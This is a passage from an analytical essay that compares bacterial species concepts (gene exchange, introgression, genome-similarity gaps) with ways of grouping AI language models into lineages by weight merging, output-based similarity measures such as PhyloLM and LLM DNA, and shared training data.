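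The researchers then compared these species with 2,446 related ones. Most pairs exchanged little or no DNA, but 11.3% of the related species exchanged it so freely with one of the original species that the two counted as a single species. *E. coli* and *Shigella*, which have separate names for historical reasons, were one such pair. Exchange generally broke down between 90% and 98% identity, which may explain why the usual cut-off of about 95% works reasonably well as a convention.

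Many pairs of species exchanged some DNA, but less than members of the same species do. Biologists use the term "introgression" for gene flow between the core genomes of distinct species. To measure it, Diop and colleagues divided the core genome into windows of 100 letters. They counted a window as transferred if, in that window, one member of a species was closer to the other species than to a fellow member of its own. On average, pairs of species had exchanged 5.2% of the core genome, and 46.3% of pairs had exchanged more than 1%. A window counts even if only one strain carries the foreign version, so the figure for a typical genome is lower.

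Two of the same researchers, Bobay and Diop, reported a lower average in a May 2024 preprint, *Introgression impacts the evolution of bacteria, but species borders are rarely fuzzy*. They found that an average of 2% of core genes were introgressed across 50 major bacterial lineages, with a high of 12% in *Campylobacter*. The earlier average of 5.2% was a share of DNA windows rather than genes, so the lower figure doesn't mean the earlier one was wrong. Bobay and Diop conclude that introgression has substantially shaped bacterial evolution without blurring species borders much, and that many of the blurred cases are probably species still separating.

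### Borders that leak

*Campylobacter* is a good test because its two best-known species, *C. jejuni* and *C. coli*, differ at around 15% of their DNA letters. The halving rule would make recombination between them almost 33,000 times rarer than between identical cells. In *Progressive genome-wide introgression in agricultural Campylobacter coli*, Sheppard, Didelot and colleagues (2012) compared 30 genomes and still found that 10–11% of the core genome in one group of *C. coli* common on farms came from *C. jejuni*, and up to 23% in a rarer group. *Epistasis, core-genome disharmony, and adaptation in recombining bacteria* gives later estimates of up to 15% and 28% for the same two groups.

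The exchange went mostly one way. *C. jejuni* and the *C. coli* strains found away from farms each had less than 2% foreign DNA. The two species presumably met more often in farm animals, and frequent contact can make up for a low chance of exchange at each encounter. The imported DNA also distorted the apparent family tree. Related *C. coli* strains appeared in three separate places when Sheppard and colleagues used overall genetic distance, but grouped together when they used only genes with no sign of *C. jejuni* ancestry.

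Hot springs in Yellowstone National Park contain a more extreme case. Birzu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025), in *Hybridization breaks species barriers in long-term coevolution of a cyanobacterial population*, sequenced more than 300 single cells of *Synechococcus*, a photosynthetic bacterium. Sequencing single cells avoided the bias of studying only strains that grow well in a laboratory. Nearly all the cells belonged to two species, which the researchers call alpha and beta. The two species are about 15% apart genetically and have lived together for hundreds of thousands of years.

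The two species share 1,448 core genes. In 675 of these, alpha cells barely differed from one another, and the few differences looked like ordinary mutations. The other 773 were up to ten times more variable, because some alpha cells carried versions from other species. More than half of the core genes have therefore crossed between species at some point and left variants behind. An individual alpha cell may still have the original version of many of these genes, so this doesn't mean that half of each alpha genome is foreign.

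The title of Birzu and colleagues' paper refers to broken barriers, but a reviewer for the journal *eLife* noted that the species remain genetically distinct. Both descriptions are fair, because every cell could still be assigned to a species from its whole genome, while a single gene could indicate the wrong one. Another reviewer was puzzled that about half the foreign DNA came from species that the sampling had not found. Those species may be extinct or live in other springs.

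The biological species concept allows some exchange with outsiders, so cases like these don't refute it, but they do force biologists to decide how much exchange is too much. Neither the smooth range of rates in *E. coli* nor the 23% of foreign DNA in *C. coli* suggests a threshold. Biologists also have to decide how to treat go-betweens. Falush and colleagues measured how well connected a population was by looking for chains of exchange partners between any two genomes and then finding the weakest link in each chain. Grouping by chains would solve the problem that descent has with hybrids, because it would put a hybrid and all its relatives in one group. But a single well-connected hybrid could then unite two populations that hardly exchange anything directly.

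### When two models can be averaged

Merging is the closest thing AI models have to recombination, and models would belong to the same lineage if merging them works. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* compares repeated merging with breeding. This report extends that comparison by treating the limits of merging as a species border.

Machine-learning researchers have a precise way to describe when averaging works. Write $L(\theta)$ for the loss of a model with weights $\theta$, a measure of how badly it does its task. Moving in a straight line from the weights $\theta_A$ of one model to the weights $\theta_B$ of another, the height of the barrier between them is

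$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \Big[ L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - (1-\lambda)L(\theta_A) - \lambda L(\theta_B) \Big].$$

The first term is the loss of a weighted average of the models, and the other two give the loss expected from averaging their scores. If the barrier is close to zero, the models have linear mode connectivity, and any average of them works about as well as its parents.

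A network with two neurons is enough to show how a barrier can arise. Suppose it computes

$$f(x) = \max(0, w_1 x) + \max(0, w_2 x).$$

With weights $(1, -1)$, the network returns the absolute value of $x$, so both 3 and −3 give 3. With weights $(-1, 1)$, it does the same with its neurons in the opposite order. The average of the two networks has weights $(0, 0)$ and returns zero for every input. If the loss is squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, both parents have a loss of 0 and their average has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. Reordering the second network's neurons makes it identical to the first and removes the barrier.

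Fine-tunes of one base usually keep its order of neurons and can be averaged, which usually doesn't work for independently trained models. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) observes that nearly all successful merging methods require the models to come from the same pretrained base. So a lineage defined by which models can be merged would usually contain the same models as one defined by descent of weights.

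The border has different causes in models than in bacteria. Bacterial genomes diverge gradually, and they recombine less as they become less similar. The two small networks above behave identically but still can't be averaged, only because their neurons are numbered differently. Renumbering the neurons removes this border, so it hardly marks separate lineages, and a sensible merging test would at least have to let engineers align the neurons first.

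Merging also doesn't hold a population together, which is the effect that makes recombination important to biologists. In the simulation by Hanage and colleagues, frequent recombination did this by pulling stray groups back. Merging two models produces a third and leaves the parents unchanged, so developers can still train the parents in different directions. Merging would keep a family of models alike only if developers stopped using the parents and built on the merged versions.

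### Relatives that merge badly

Coming from the same base doesn't guarantee a good merge. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, set out to discover why some fine-tunes survive merging better than others. They define the mergeability of an update, meaning a set of weight changes, as its average score on its own task after merging with randomly chosen others:

$$S(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{score of } \theta + M(\Delta, \Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_k) \text{ on the task of } \Delta\,\big],$$

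where $\theta$ is the base model, $M$ is the merging method and $\Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_k$ are the random partners.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, 1,931 multiple-choice questions, and it answered 1,107 correctly. For each of the other 824, they trained a separate LoRA adapter on a relevant Wikipedia page to teach the model that one fact, and 639 of these adapters corrected the mistake. They then merged each successful adapter with random sets of others and asked the merged model that adapter's question again. The adapters' scores varied much more than they would have by chance if all were equally robust, with some facts surviving merges far more reliably than others.

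Facts survived merging more often if the base model had come close to the right answer before training, and this was the best predictor of survival. In a second experiment with 81 adapters for whole tasks, all built on the same Mistral model, the tasks that the base model already did fairly well also survived best. The size of the weight changes was a poor predictor overall, though the least mergeable group of task adapters had unusually large ones. Rahamim and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which longer fine-tuning made models harder to merge. This is the closest parallel to bacterial divergence, since a fine-tune that differs enough from its base may eventually become incompatible with other fine-tunes of the same base.

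Another of their results fits the species comparison less well. Adapters with a perfect score kept their fact almost regardless of which partners they were merged with, including partners that merged badly themselves. Mergeability therefore seems to be mostly a property of the individual update, whereas the ability to interbreed is a relation between two organisms. A strict merging test would exclude a fragile adapter from its family because it loses its one fact in most merges, even though the adapted model is almost identical to the others in that family.

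A merge can succeed in two senses. The merged model may simply work, or it may also keep what each parent had learned. For example, a merged model may be fluent but have forgotten a fact that one parent had learned. The first sense is probably better for defining lineage, since it depends only on whether the parts fit together at all. Rahamim and colleagues measured success in the second sense and didn't try any merges across base models, so their scores can't be used to locate a border between families.

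The kinship study looked at how the similarity of the parents affects a merge. It defines kinship as the similarity between the parents' changes to the base model's weights:

$$r = \mathrm{sim}(\delta_1, \delta_2), \qquad \delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

The researchers tried three measures of kinship, including cosine similarity, which is 1 when both parents changed in the same direction and 0 when their changes have nothing in common. The gain from a merge is the merged model's average score on six benchmarks minus the average of its parents' scores. Among public merges of Mistral-7B derivatives, higher kinship went with smaller gains (correlation −0.45, p = 0.098). Higher kinship also went, more strongly, with smaller changes in either direction (−0.66, p = 0.008). These p-values imply a sample of only about fifteen merges. The researchers liken the pattern to inbreeding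 because merging parents that are too similar adds little.

In a controlled experiment on three benchmarks, the researchers started from three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B with kinship close to zero, meaning that their changes had almost nothing in common. Merging them in pairs did little harm, changing the average score by −0.6, −0.03 and +1.84 points. Later merges with a kinship of about 0.57 lost nearly four points. When the researchers always merged the best models available, the best score stopped rising at 68.72. Adding a less related partner raised it slightly, to 69.06.

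So closer kinship between models doesn't always make exchange easier, whereas greater similarity between bacterial genomes always does. Kinship also can't show where one lineage ends and another begins, because its formula measures both models' changes from a shared base model, and models with different bases don't have one.

### From Qwen to Llama

In *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, Chen and colleagues propose HeteroFusion, a method designed to cross that border. It transfers skills between Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which have different internal dimensions. It works on LoRA adapters trained on top of the two models rather than averaging the models themselves. These adapters consist of pairs of small matrices, $B$ and $A$.

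1. The developers train one adapter on Llama for a single task and several on Qwen for other tasks.
2. They match parts of the two models by function, so that an attention matrix in Qwen corresponds to the same type of matrix in Llama. They match the layers by counting from the end.
3. A separate neural network takes in all the adapters' weights and computes a correction $\Delta B$ for the Llama adapter, filtering out signals that look noisy or contradictory.
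4. The Llama adapter's new matrix is $B + \alpha\,\Delta B$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The matrix $A$ doesn't change, which keeps the result within directions that Llama's own adapter already uses.

Chen and colleagues trained the separate network to do this on 300 examples from each task, including the tasks that the Qwen adapters had learned. They then tested the resulting Llama model on six datasets that require extracting information from text, such as the names of people or the relations between them. The scores are averages of F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100.

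| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Separate Llama specialist for each task | 78.42 |
| HeteroFusion, from Qwen to Llama | 71.38 |
| Llama trained on the same small set of examples | 67.60 |
| FuseLLM, a distillation method | 63.15 |
| Merging Llama specialists, six methods | 45.32–52.65 |

Transfer from a different model family beat merging within a single family by almost 20 points, but the merging methods had no training examples to work with. The fairest comparison is with the Llama model trained on the same few hundred examples and nothing else, which scored 67.60. Transfer between families therefore added at most 3.78 points. Some of this gain might come from the extra network rather than from Qwen's adapters, and a run with scrambled Qwen adapters would help to separate the two effects.

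The method also did well in other settings. When Llama and Mistral were the sources and Qwen the recipient, it scored 69.84, against 58.66 for distillation. On GLUE, a set of general language tasks, it led only slightly, with 82.58 against 81.36 for distillation and 81.04 for the best same-base merge. Merging within a family thus did badly on the extraction tasks but quite well on the general ones. When Chen and colleagues added four irrelevant Llama adapters, HeteroFusion still scored 70.55, while the same-base merging methods fell to between 20 and 25, so sharing a base did not stop unsuitable adapters from harming the merge.

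HeteroFusion resembles introgression more than the union of two species. The recipient remains a Llama, with its original weights intact and a small adapter on top, much as farm strains remained *C. coli* after taking in *C. jejuni* DNA. However, the extra network uses Qwen's weights to compute a change that suits Llama rather than copying any of them unaltered, whereas the foreign DNA in *C. coli* is still recognizable as *C. jejuni* DNA.

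### A border that better tools can move

If models that can't be merged belong to separate lineages, then better merging methods can change the number of lineages. Qwen and Llama would have been separate lineages before HeteroFusion and perhaps not afterwards, even though neither model had changed. It would be odd for lineages to change this way, and it suggests that the test measures the state of engineering at least as much as anything about the models.

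A defender could reply that barriers to genetic exchange can change in bacteria too. Disabling one repair gene raises recombination in *Salmonella* 100-fold, and nobody concludes that the species of *Salmonella* were never real. But biologists can judge species by what bacteria do in nature, where the repair system usually works. The equivalent for AI would be to count only the merges that developers actually make. By that measure, Qwen and Llama are clearly separate for now, since most merges combine models from one base.

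Counting actual merges makes the border more stable, but it brings in causes that have little to do with compatibility. A company that keeps its weights private prevents outsiders from merging its models, just as an ocean can prevent two populations of animals from meeting. The company itself may never merge two fine-tunes of the same base because it has no use for the result. By this standard, many of the most capable models would be like the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, which exchanges little if any DNA, and the concept would not help us group them.

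It may be more useful to ask how much work an exchange takes than whether it is possible. Two fine-tunes of one base can often be averaged in minutes without any training. For two independently trained models of the same design, someone has to align their neurons first, and the result may still be worse. Moving skills from Qwen to Llama took an additional network and 300 examples per task. The work increases with the distance between models, roughly as recombination falls with divergence in bacteria, and it is a practical measure of how easily an improvement or a flaw in one model's weights can spread to another.

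Defining a lineage as a group of models that can exchange parts requires a limit on how much training the exchange may involve. The most defensible limit is probably zero, because it separates combining existing weights from teaching a model something new. Without a limit, all language models would belong to the same lineage, because an exchange could then include training Llama on text generated by Qwen, which is ordinary distillation.

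## Lineage as a cluster of similar models

Descent and exchange can both be hard to observe, because an ancestor may be lost and nobody may have tried a particular merge. A third view avoids this problem by defining a lineage as any group of models that cluster together on a measure of current similarity, whatever their history. Bacteriologists have defined species largely in this way since the 1980s, and they still disagree about whether the clusters exist in nature or only in their databases.

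### From 70% to 95%

Early bacteriologists sorted bacteria by traits they could observe in culture, such as shape, movement and the sugars a strain ferments. Later, DNA–DNA hybridization let bacteriologists measure how closely two strains are related. A laboratory heats the DNA of both strains until the double strands separate, mixes the two samples, and measures how readily DNA from one strain pairs with DNA from the other as the mixture cools. *Clades, classifications, and claims* recounts that in 1987 a committee proposed that a species should include strains with about 70% relatedness or more on this test. The mixed double strands also had to melt within 5°C of pure ones.

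The 70% figure came from early studies, mostly of the family that includes *E. coli*, according to Konstantinidis (2023) in *Sequence‐discrete species for prokaryotes and other microbes*. These studies found that strains above 70% tended to share traits that set them apart from their relatives below it. When genome sequencing became practical, Konstantinidis and colleagues showed that 70% hybridization corresponds to about 95% average nucleotide identity (ANI), the average percentage of matching DNA letters in the genes that two genomes share. ANI then replaced the laborious hybridization test.

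FastANI, a widely used program, cuts one genome into pieces 3,000 letters long, finds the best match for each piece in the other genome, and averages the percentage of matching letters. The average leaves out genes that only one genome has. Two strains can therefore score above 95% even if they differ in 20–30% of their genes, which is common within a species.

This history gives no particular reason to choose 95%, and not everyone uses it. According to *An integrated genomic framework for Aeromonas genomic species delineation*, two major databases disagree about some species of *Aeromonas*, a genus of mostly aquatic bacteria, because one sets the threshold at 95% and the other at 96%.

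### Eight billion comparisons

Intermediate genomes are a problem for a similarity threshold, just as hybrid models are a problem for descent. If genomes A and B match at 96%, and B and C also match at 96%, but A and C match at only 93%, a 95% rule puts B in the same species as both A and C but puts A and C in different species.

A gap in genome similarity would solve this. If hardly any pairs of genomes fell between, say, 83% and 95%, such chains would be rare, and a threshold anywhere in that range would produce nearly the same groups. The threshold would then only be a convenient way to find clusters that already exist among bacteria.

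In *High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries*, Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues (2018) compared 89,499 genomes from a public database with one another to look for a gap in average nucleotide identity (ANI). About 680 million of the 8.01 billion comparisons gave an ANI of at least 76%, and the other pairs were too distant for the program to measure reliably. Only 17 million comparisons, 2.5% of the measurable ones and 0.21% of the total, fell between 83% and 95%, with a peak on either side of that range.

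The 95% rule also agreed well with the species names bacteriologists had already given. Of the pairs that shared a species name, 98.5% scored at least 95%. Of the pairs that scored at least 95%, 93.1% shared a name, and most of the exceptions paired *E. coli* with *Shigella*.

### Could the database have created the gap?

Laboratories repeatedly sequence the strains that cause disease or make money rather than sampling bacteria at random, and the database held more than 5,000 genomes of *E. coli* alone. Murray, Gao and Wu (2021), in *Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species*, argue that this uneven sampling could have produced the gap.

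They simulated a family tree with 3,000 tips that branched at a constant rate, so it contained no species borders. As expected, the number of pairs fell steadily as similarity rose. They then gave 30 of the tips two very close relatives each, as if a laboratory had sequenced near-copies of a few strains. A second peak appeared near 100%, and the valley beside it looked like a species border.

In the simulation without borders, only 0.11% of pairs fell between 83% and 95% similarity, less than the 0.21% in the real data. Any genome has few close relatives and a vast number of distant ones, so pairs at intermediate similarity will always be a tiny fraction. The 0.21% figure, the most quoted number in the survey, is therefore not evidence of a gap. The case for a gap depends on the peak above 95%, and the height of that peak depends on how many near-copies laboratories have sequenced.

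Murray and colleagues also resampled the real genomes, taking two from each of 397 well-studied species. The peak near 100% remained when they picked the two at random, but flattened when they picked the two most different. They then tested the 95% rule on 3,000 genomes chosen for diversity, comparing each with its closest match. The two rates of agreement with species names fell to 73.4% and 83.3%. They also saw no reason why one threshold should suit all bacteria, since mutations accumulate at different rates in different species.

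In their reply to this critique, Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues (2021) object that picking the two most different members of each species is also a biased way to sample, and that a few misnamed or contaminated genomes could flatten the peak. They also point to an earlier check in which they removed the most heavily sequenced clusters one by one. If those clusters had created the gap, the share of intermediate pairs should have kept rising, but it barely changed and then fell after about ten removals.

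They concede more about varying mutation rates. They expect the rates to stay close to an average, but say 95% was never meant as a hard limit. Some populations of *Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic ocean bacterium, have their gap at 90–92%, while members of *Bacillus anthracis*, which causes anthrax, are all more than 99% alike.

Murray and colleagues were right that the database could not settle the question. But their simulation shows only that biased sampling can produce a gap, not that it produced this one.

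### DNA straight from the environment

Sequencing all the DNA in a sample of water or soil avoids the bias towards strains that people choose to grow. In *Consistent Metagenome-Derived Metrics Verify and Delineate Bacterial Species Boundaries*, Olm, Crits-Christoph and colleagues (2020) used genomes assembled this way from the stools of 160 premature infants, from the oceans and from a meadow. All three collections had a clearer gap near 95% than the reference database did.

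Murray and colleagues reply that assembling genomes from mixed fragments favours common strains, which could hide intermediate ones. Researchers can avoid this by matching the raw fragments directly to a reference genome, so that rare strains contribute too. Rodriguez-R and colleagues report that in most such comparisons, many fragments match the reference above 95% or below 85%, and few fall in between.

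The clusters are less distinct when researchers pool samples from distant places. In the oceans, *Thaumarchaeota*, a group of microbes that are not bacteria, form distinct populations at different depths. A biologist who compared one genome from each depth would get similarity values spread from 89% to nearly 100%. Freshwater bacteria seem to be different, since *Geographic population structure and distinct intra-population dynamics of globally abundant freshwater bacteria* reports species that stay discrete across continents.

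Some bacteria fall within the supposed gap. *Revised taxonomic classification of the Stenotrophomonas genomes* reports that about half of all ANI values among 2,213 *Stenotrophomonas* genomes were between 90% and 94.7%. Some other strains match typical *E. coli* at 90–93%. Rodriguez-R and colleagues would class these strains as separate species because they are rarely abundant in the human gut and seem to live elsewhere. That may well be right, but it relies on ecology rather than similarity to separate the species.

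The gap is probably real as a common pattern within one habitat. It isn't universal, and intermediate strains are rare rather than absent.

### A second gap

Recent work has also found gaps within species. *An ANI gap within bacterial species* (Rodriguez-R, Conrad and colleagues, 2023) examined 18,123 complete genomes from 330 species. Among genome pairs above 96% ANI, only 235,527 fell between 99.2% and 99.8%, compared with the roughly 642,000 expected if the pairs had been spread evenly. About 70% of the species had a clear gap in that range, and half of the rest contained genomes too similar to test.

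An even spread is a weak standard of comparison, and outbreaks that produce many near-identical genomes could again create a peak near 100%. Better evidence comes from *Salinibacter ruber*, a bacterium that lives in salt ponds. The researchers randomly chose 162 strains for sequencing from two sites about 2,000 km apart. Among these, 0.35% of comparisons fell between 99.6% and 99.8%, compared with the 1.24% expected from an even spread.

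Conrad, Brink and colleagues (2024), in *Microbial species and intraspecies units exist and are maintained by ecological cohesiveness*, attribute both gaps to shared ecology combined with frequent recombination. *A natural ANI gap that can define intra-species units of bacteriophages* describes a similar gap within species of viruses that infect bacteria. But the position of the gap varies between species. According to *Genomic-enabled classification of three Mycobacteroides abscessus subspecies*, the border between subspecies lies at about 98% in 2,006 genomes of *Mycobacteroides abscessus*, a relative of the tuberculosis bacterium. *E. coli* has a gap at 97–98% and another near 99.5%.

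A second gap means that someone still has to choose the level at which to count lineages, even though gaps were supposed to mark a natural boundary. *E. coli* has at least three candidate levels. Counting at 95% gives one lineage, while counting at 99.5% gives a great many.

### Prompts as genes

Researchers have applied the same idea to AI models by comparing what the models write. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method from population genetics, where biologists compare two populations by how often each variant (allele) of a gene occurs. It treats a model as a population, a prompt as a gene, and each possible next token as an allele.

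Yax and colleagues took lines of mathematics or computer code from recent test sets, cut each off after 20 to 100 characters, and had every model continue the text many times. If $P_1(a|g)$ is the share of the first model's continuations of prompt $g$ that begin with token $a$, the similarity of two models is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)^2\right)\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_2(a|g)^2\right)}},$$

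and the distance between them is $D = -\log S$. Suppose there is one prompt, which the first model continues with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, while the second splits evenly. The top of the fraction is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and the bottom is $\sqrt{0.68 \times 0.5} \approx 0.583$. The similarity is about 0.86 and the distance about 0.15.

Models that split text into tokens differently would seem to disagree even when they wrote the same word, so the researchers compared the first four characters of each continuation instead. They used 128 prompts with 32 continuations each, or 4,096 short queries per model. The method needs no access to the weights, so it also works on models that companies keep private.

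A standard algorithm called neighbour joining then turns the distances into a tree:

1. Attach all $n$ models to one central point.
2. Score every pair by $(n-2)\,d(i,j) - \sum_k d(i,k) - \sum_k d(j,k)$. A low score means that the two are close to each other and far from the rest.
3. Join the pair with the lowest score at a new branching point, which replaces both of them.
4. Recalculate the distances and repeat until the tree is complete.

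The algorithm produces a tree from any table of distances, even distances between cities, so a tree alone is not evidence of descent. Yax and colleagues therefore tested it on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose developers had disclosed their ancestry. With mathematics prompts, it recovered the branching correctly. With code prompts, the branching was still correct but the root was misplaced.

They then ran it on 111 open models and 45 closed ones. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear clusters. However, the algorithm puts every model at the tip of a branch, even one like Mistral 7B that is the parent of others in the tree, so the tree shows which models are close but not which came first.

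The distances also predicted models' scores on six standard benchmarks. When the researchers left out one family and predicted its scores from the others, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.68 on average. Similarity can therefore help predict ability, even where it is unclear what it shows about ancestry.

### What LLM DNA inherits

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare whole answers in *LLM DNA*. They gave 305 models 600 prompts, 100 from each of six question sets. A separate model converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that "holiday" and "vacation" get similar lists. The researchers joined each model's 600 lists end to end and used a random projection to compress the result into 128 numbers, which they call the model's DNA.

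Their definition requires that distances between DNAs follow differences in behaviour. If $d_H(f_1,f_2)$ measures how much two models' outputs differ across all possible prompts, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are their DNAs, then

$$c_1\, d_H(f_1,f_2) \;\le\; \lVert \tau_1-\tau_2 \rVert \;\le\; c_2\, d_H(f_1,f_2)$$

for two positive constants. With $c_1 = 0.9$ and $c_2 = 1.1$, models whose behaviour differs by 10 units have DNAs between 9 and 11 units apart. Wu and colleagues prove that such a representation exists for any finite set of models.

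They also prove that if one model derives from another and *still behaves almost the same*, their DNAs will be close, a property they call inheritance. This follows directly from the right-hand side of the inequality. The proof never uses the fact that one model came from the other, so the result applies equally to two unrelated models that happen to behave alike. It is also narrower than its name suggests, because it doesn't cover a fine-tune that behaves very differently from its parent.

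Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and measured how far its DNA shifted. Training on ten problems moved it by 0.69, and training on 10,000 moved it by only 0.80. Such a large shift after ten problems is suspicious. The default settings add some randomness to the answers, so even the original model would probably show some distance from itself on a second run. We would need to know that distance to tell how much of the 0.69 came from training.

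The method did well as a test of ancestry. The researchers took 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs, and trained a classifier on 80% of them. On the rest, it was right about 93% of the time with the best of three text-conversion models, compared with 74% for a classifier based on PhyloLM. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models landed near other Qwen models, as their inherited weights would suggest. But the study included no model above 70 billion weights, so it could not show whether the distilled models had also moved towards their much larger teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

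### Family trees from overused words

Some researchers look at style alone. Sam Paech, who maintains a creative-writing benchmark called EQ-Bench, has models write fiction and records the words and phrases each one overuses. *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* (Breunig, 2025) describes how Paech uses software made for biologists to arrange the models in a tree based on these profiles.

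In May 2025 a new version of DeepSeek-R1 appeared near Google's Gemini on this tree, whereas the earlier version had been near OpenAI's models. Paech thinks DeepSeek had probably switched to Gemini as a source of synthetic training text. If so, the tree is useful for detecting a change of teacher, but a change in the words a model tends to use is a weak reason to say that it has moved to another lineage.

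### Do AI models have a gap?

The answer depends on whether one compares weights or behaviour. Weights can show a sharp gap between related and unrelated models. In the neuron-by-neuron test by Zhu and colleagues, the p-values for related pairs were far from those for unrelated pairs, with none in between, although p-values measure evidence rather than similarity. But the test detects a shared initialization, so this gap groups models the same way descent does.

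Cruder comparisons of weights don't show a gap between related and unrelated models. With the fingerprint used against Huawei's Pangu model, scores for unrelated pairs overlapped with scores for pairs from the same series.

Nobody seems to have carried out a survey of model behaviour like that of the 90,000 genomes. The 93% accuracy of LLM DNA does not establish a gap, because a classifier will draw a boundary even through a continuum. The pairs also left out most of the intermediate cases, since half were documented relatives and half were random. Murray and colleagues created a false species border in much the same way, by adding a few very close relatives to an otherwise continuous population.

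A survey of every public model would have this problem too. Hugging Face is full of quantized copies and light fine-tunes, which would produce a tall peak near perfect similarity even if the original models varied smoothly. A fairer survey would first compare only base models, then add derivatives in proportion to how much their developers had changed them.

Even if such a survey found a gap between AI models, it would reflect what developers had chosen to build so far, and they could fill it. An engineer can average two fine-tunes of one base model in any proportion, whereas a bacterium halfway between two species is hard to breed. Training one model on another's text for progressively longer would presumably also produce a series of intermediates.

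### Alike without descent

Similarity is better evidence of shared history in bacteria than in AI models. An enormous number of DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so unrelated bacteria that adapt to the same way of life will hardly ever evolve the same sequence across their whole genomes. Two genomes that match at 97% almost certainly share ancestors or have exchanged DNA.

No such safeguard exists for text. A model's next token is a behavior, so despite the genetic vocabulary, it is more like a bacterium's ability to ferment a sugar than like its genes. The nearest equivalent of DNA is the model's weights. PhyloLM and LLM DNA in effect classify models the way bacteriologists classified bacteria before they could compare DNA, though with far more traits.

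Shared training data alone can make models similar. PhyloLM's tree mixes Meta's OPT, the Pythia models and one of the Falcon models with some of OpenAI's early GPT-3 models. Different organizations made them, but Yax and colleagues note that OPT, Pythia and that Falcon model all learned from versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They suspect the GPT-3 models did too. Many recent models write fiction with a character named Elara, and Breunig expects more such similarities as developers share datasets or generate them with the same models.

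LLM DNA has also matched some unlikely pairs of models. Wu and colleagues list fifteen pairs that their classifier called related although Hugging Face had no record of the relationship, and they conclude that many such cases reflect missing records. This is plausible for most of the fifteen, since both models are Qwens or derive from one. But the classifier also matched a small Qwen derivative with both OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Meta's Llama 3, and a Falcon model with a Qwen. Shared data could explain these three pairs, or the classifier could be wrong.

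Similar goals may have the same effect. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that capable models come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways because they all model the same reality. Their evidence was that better language models agreed more with image models about which items resemble each other. The agreement was still low, reaching about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the hypothesis is right, clusters of similar models should become more alike as the models improve, and a count of lineages based on similarity would fall even if every developer started from scratch.

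The tree in LLM DNA seems to mix progress with ancestry. It runs from Google's older Flan-T5 models towards Llama and Qwen, and Wu and colleagues read this as the actual path of evolution. But Flan-T5 has a different design, and neither Llama nor Qwen inherited its weights, so this part of the tree shows how models changed over the years.

A defender of the similarity view can accept all of this, because the view was never meant to recover a model's history. Two models that behave the same may deserve to count as one for many purposes, whatever their origins. But this requires a stable measure of behaviour, and the results depend on which prompts are used.

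Yax and colleagues had to choose prompts that separate models without making them all look unrelated. Nearly every model completes "May the force be with" with "you", so a test made of such prompts would put them all in a single lineage. If every model continued every prompt differently, each would count as its own lineage. Average nucleotide identity (ANI) is calculated over whatever genes two genomes share, so 95% means much the same in any laboratory, but a similarity of 0.95 between two models can't be interpreted without knowing the prompts.

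The ranking of distances between models is more stable than their absolute values. Wu and colleagues calculated the distances twice, once from questions about reading and common sense and once from sentence-completion tasks. The two sets correlated at 0.78, and the researchers call the structure stable, but one set accounts for only about 61% of the variation in the other. Close relatives will probably stay together under most prompts, while models at intermediate distances, which make the count of lineages uncertain, could easily change rank.

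## Lineage as a matter of purpose, with no single correct count

Each of the three views so far requires a choice: how to class a model with mixed parts, how much training an exchange may involve, or which prompts to compare models on. Pluralists about species think biologists face similar choices, with no single right answer, because people sort organisms for different reasons. Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of a species, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* entry. Monists hope that one of these, or a better future definition, will prove correct. Charles Darwin took the opposite view, and in an 1856 letter he attributed naturalists' quarrels to "trying to define the indefinable".

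### One square metre of roadside

*Bacterial genospecies that are not ecologically coherent* (Kumar, Lad and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of 72 bacteria from one square metre of roadside in York, England. The bacteria live in small lumps on plant roots and supply the plant with nitrogen. Half came from vetch and half from clover.

The number of species depended on the criterion. Comparing the 16S rRNA gene, which bacteriologists have long used as a first check, gave one species, *Rhizobium leguminosarum*, because the sequences differed at only a single letter. Average nucleotide identity gave five. Representative strains from the same cluster matched at 96.3% or more, and strains from different clusters at 94.6% or less. Grouping by host plant gave two, because some strains can colonize only vetches and their relatives, and others only clovers. The genes that determine the host are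 usually on a plasmid. Neither the division by host nor the range of sugars and other compounds that the strains can live on matches the five clusters.

Kumar and colleagues propose giving each bacterial strain two labels, a species name based on its core genes and a "biovar" name based on the movable genes that give it a particular way of life. The name "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B" similarly includes both the family that supplied the weights, Qwen, and the teacher that supplied the training text, DeepSeek-R1.

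### Why the criteria disagree

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has argued for years that we should expect cases like this. *Speciation without Species* (Doolittle, 2019) describes three processes that can group bacteria into clusters: recombination among relatives, competition within an ecological niche, and the gain and loss of whole genes. The three processes need not produce the same clusters.

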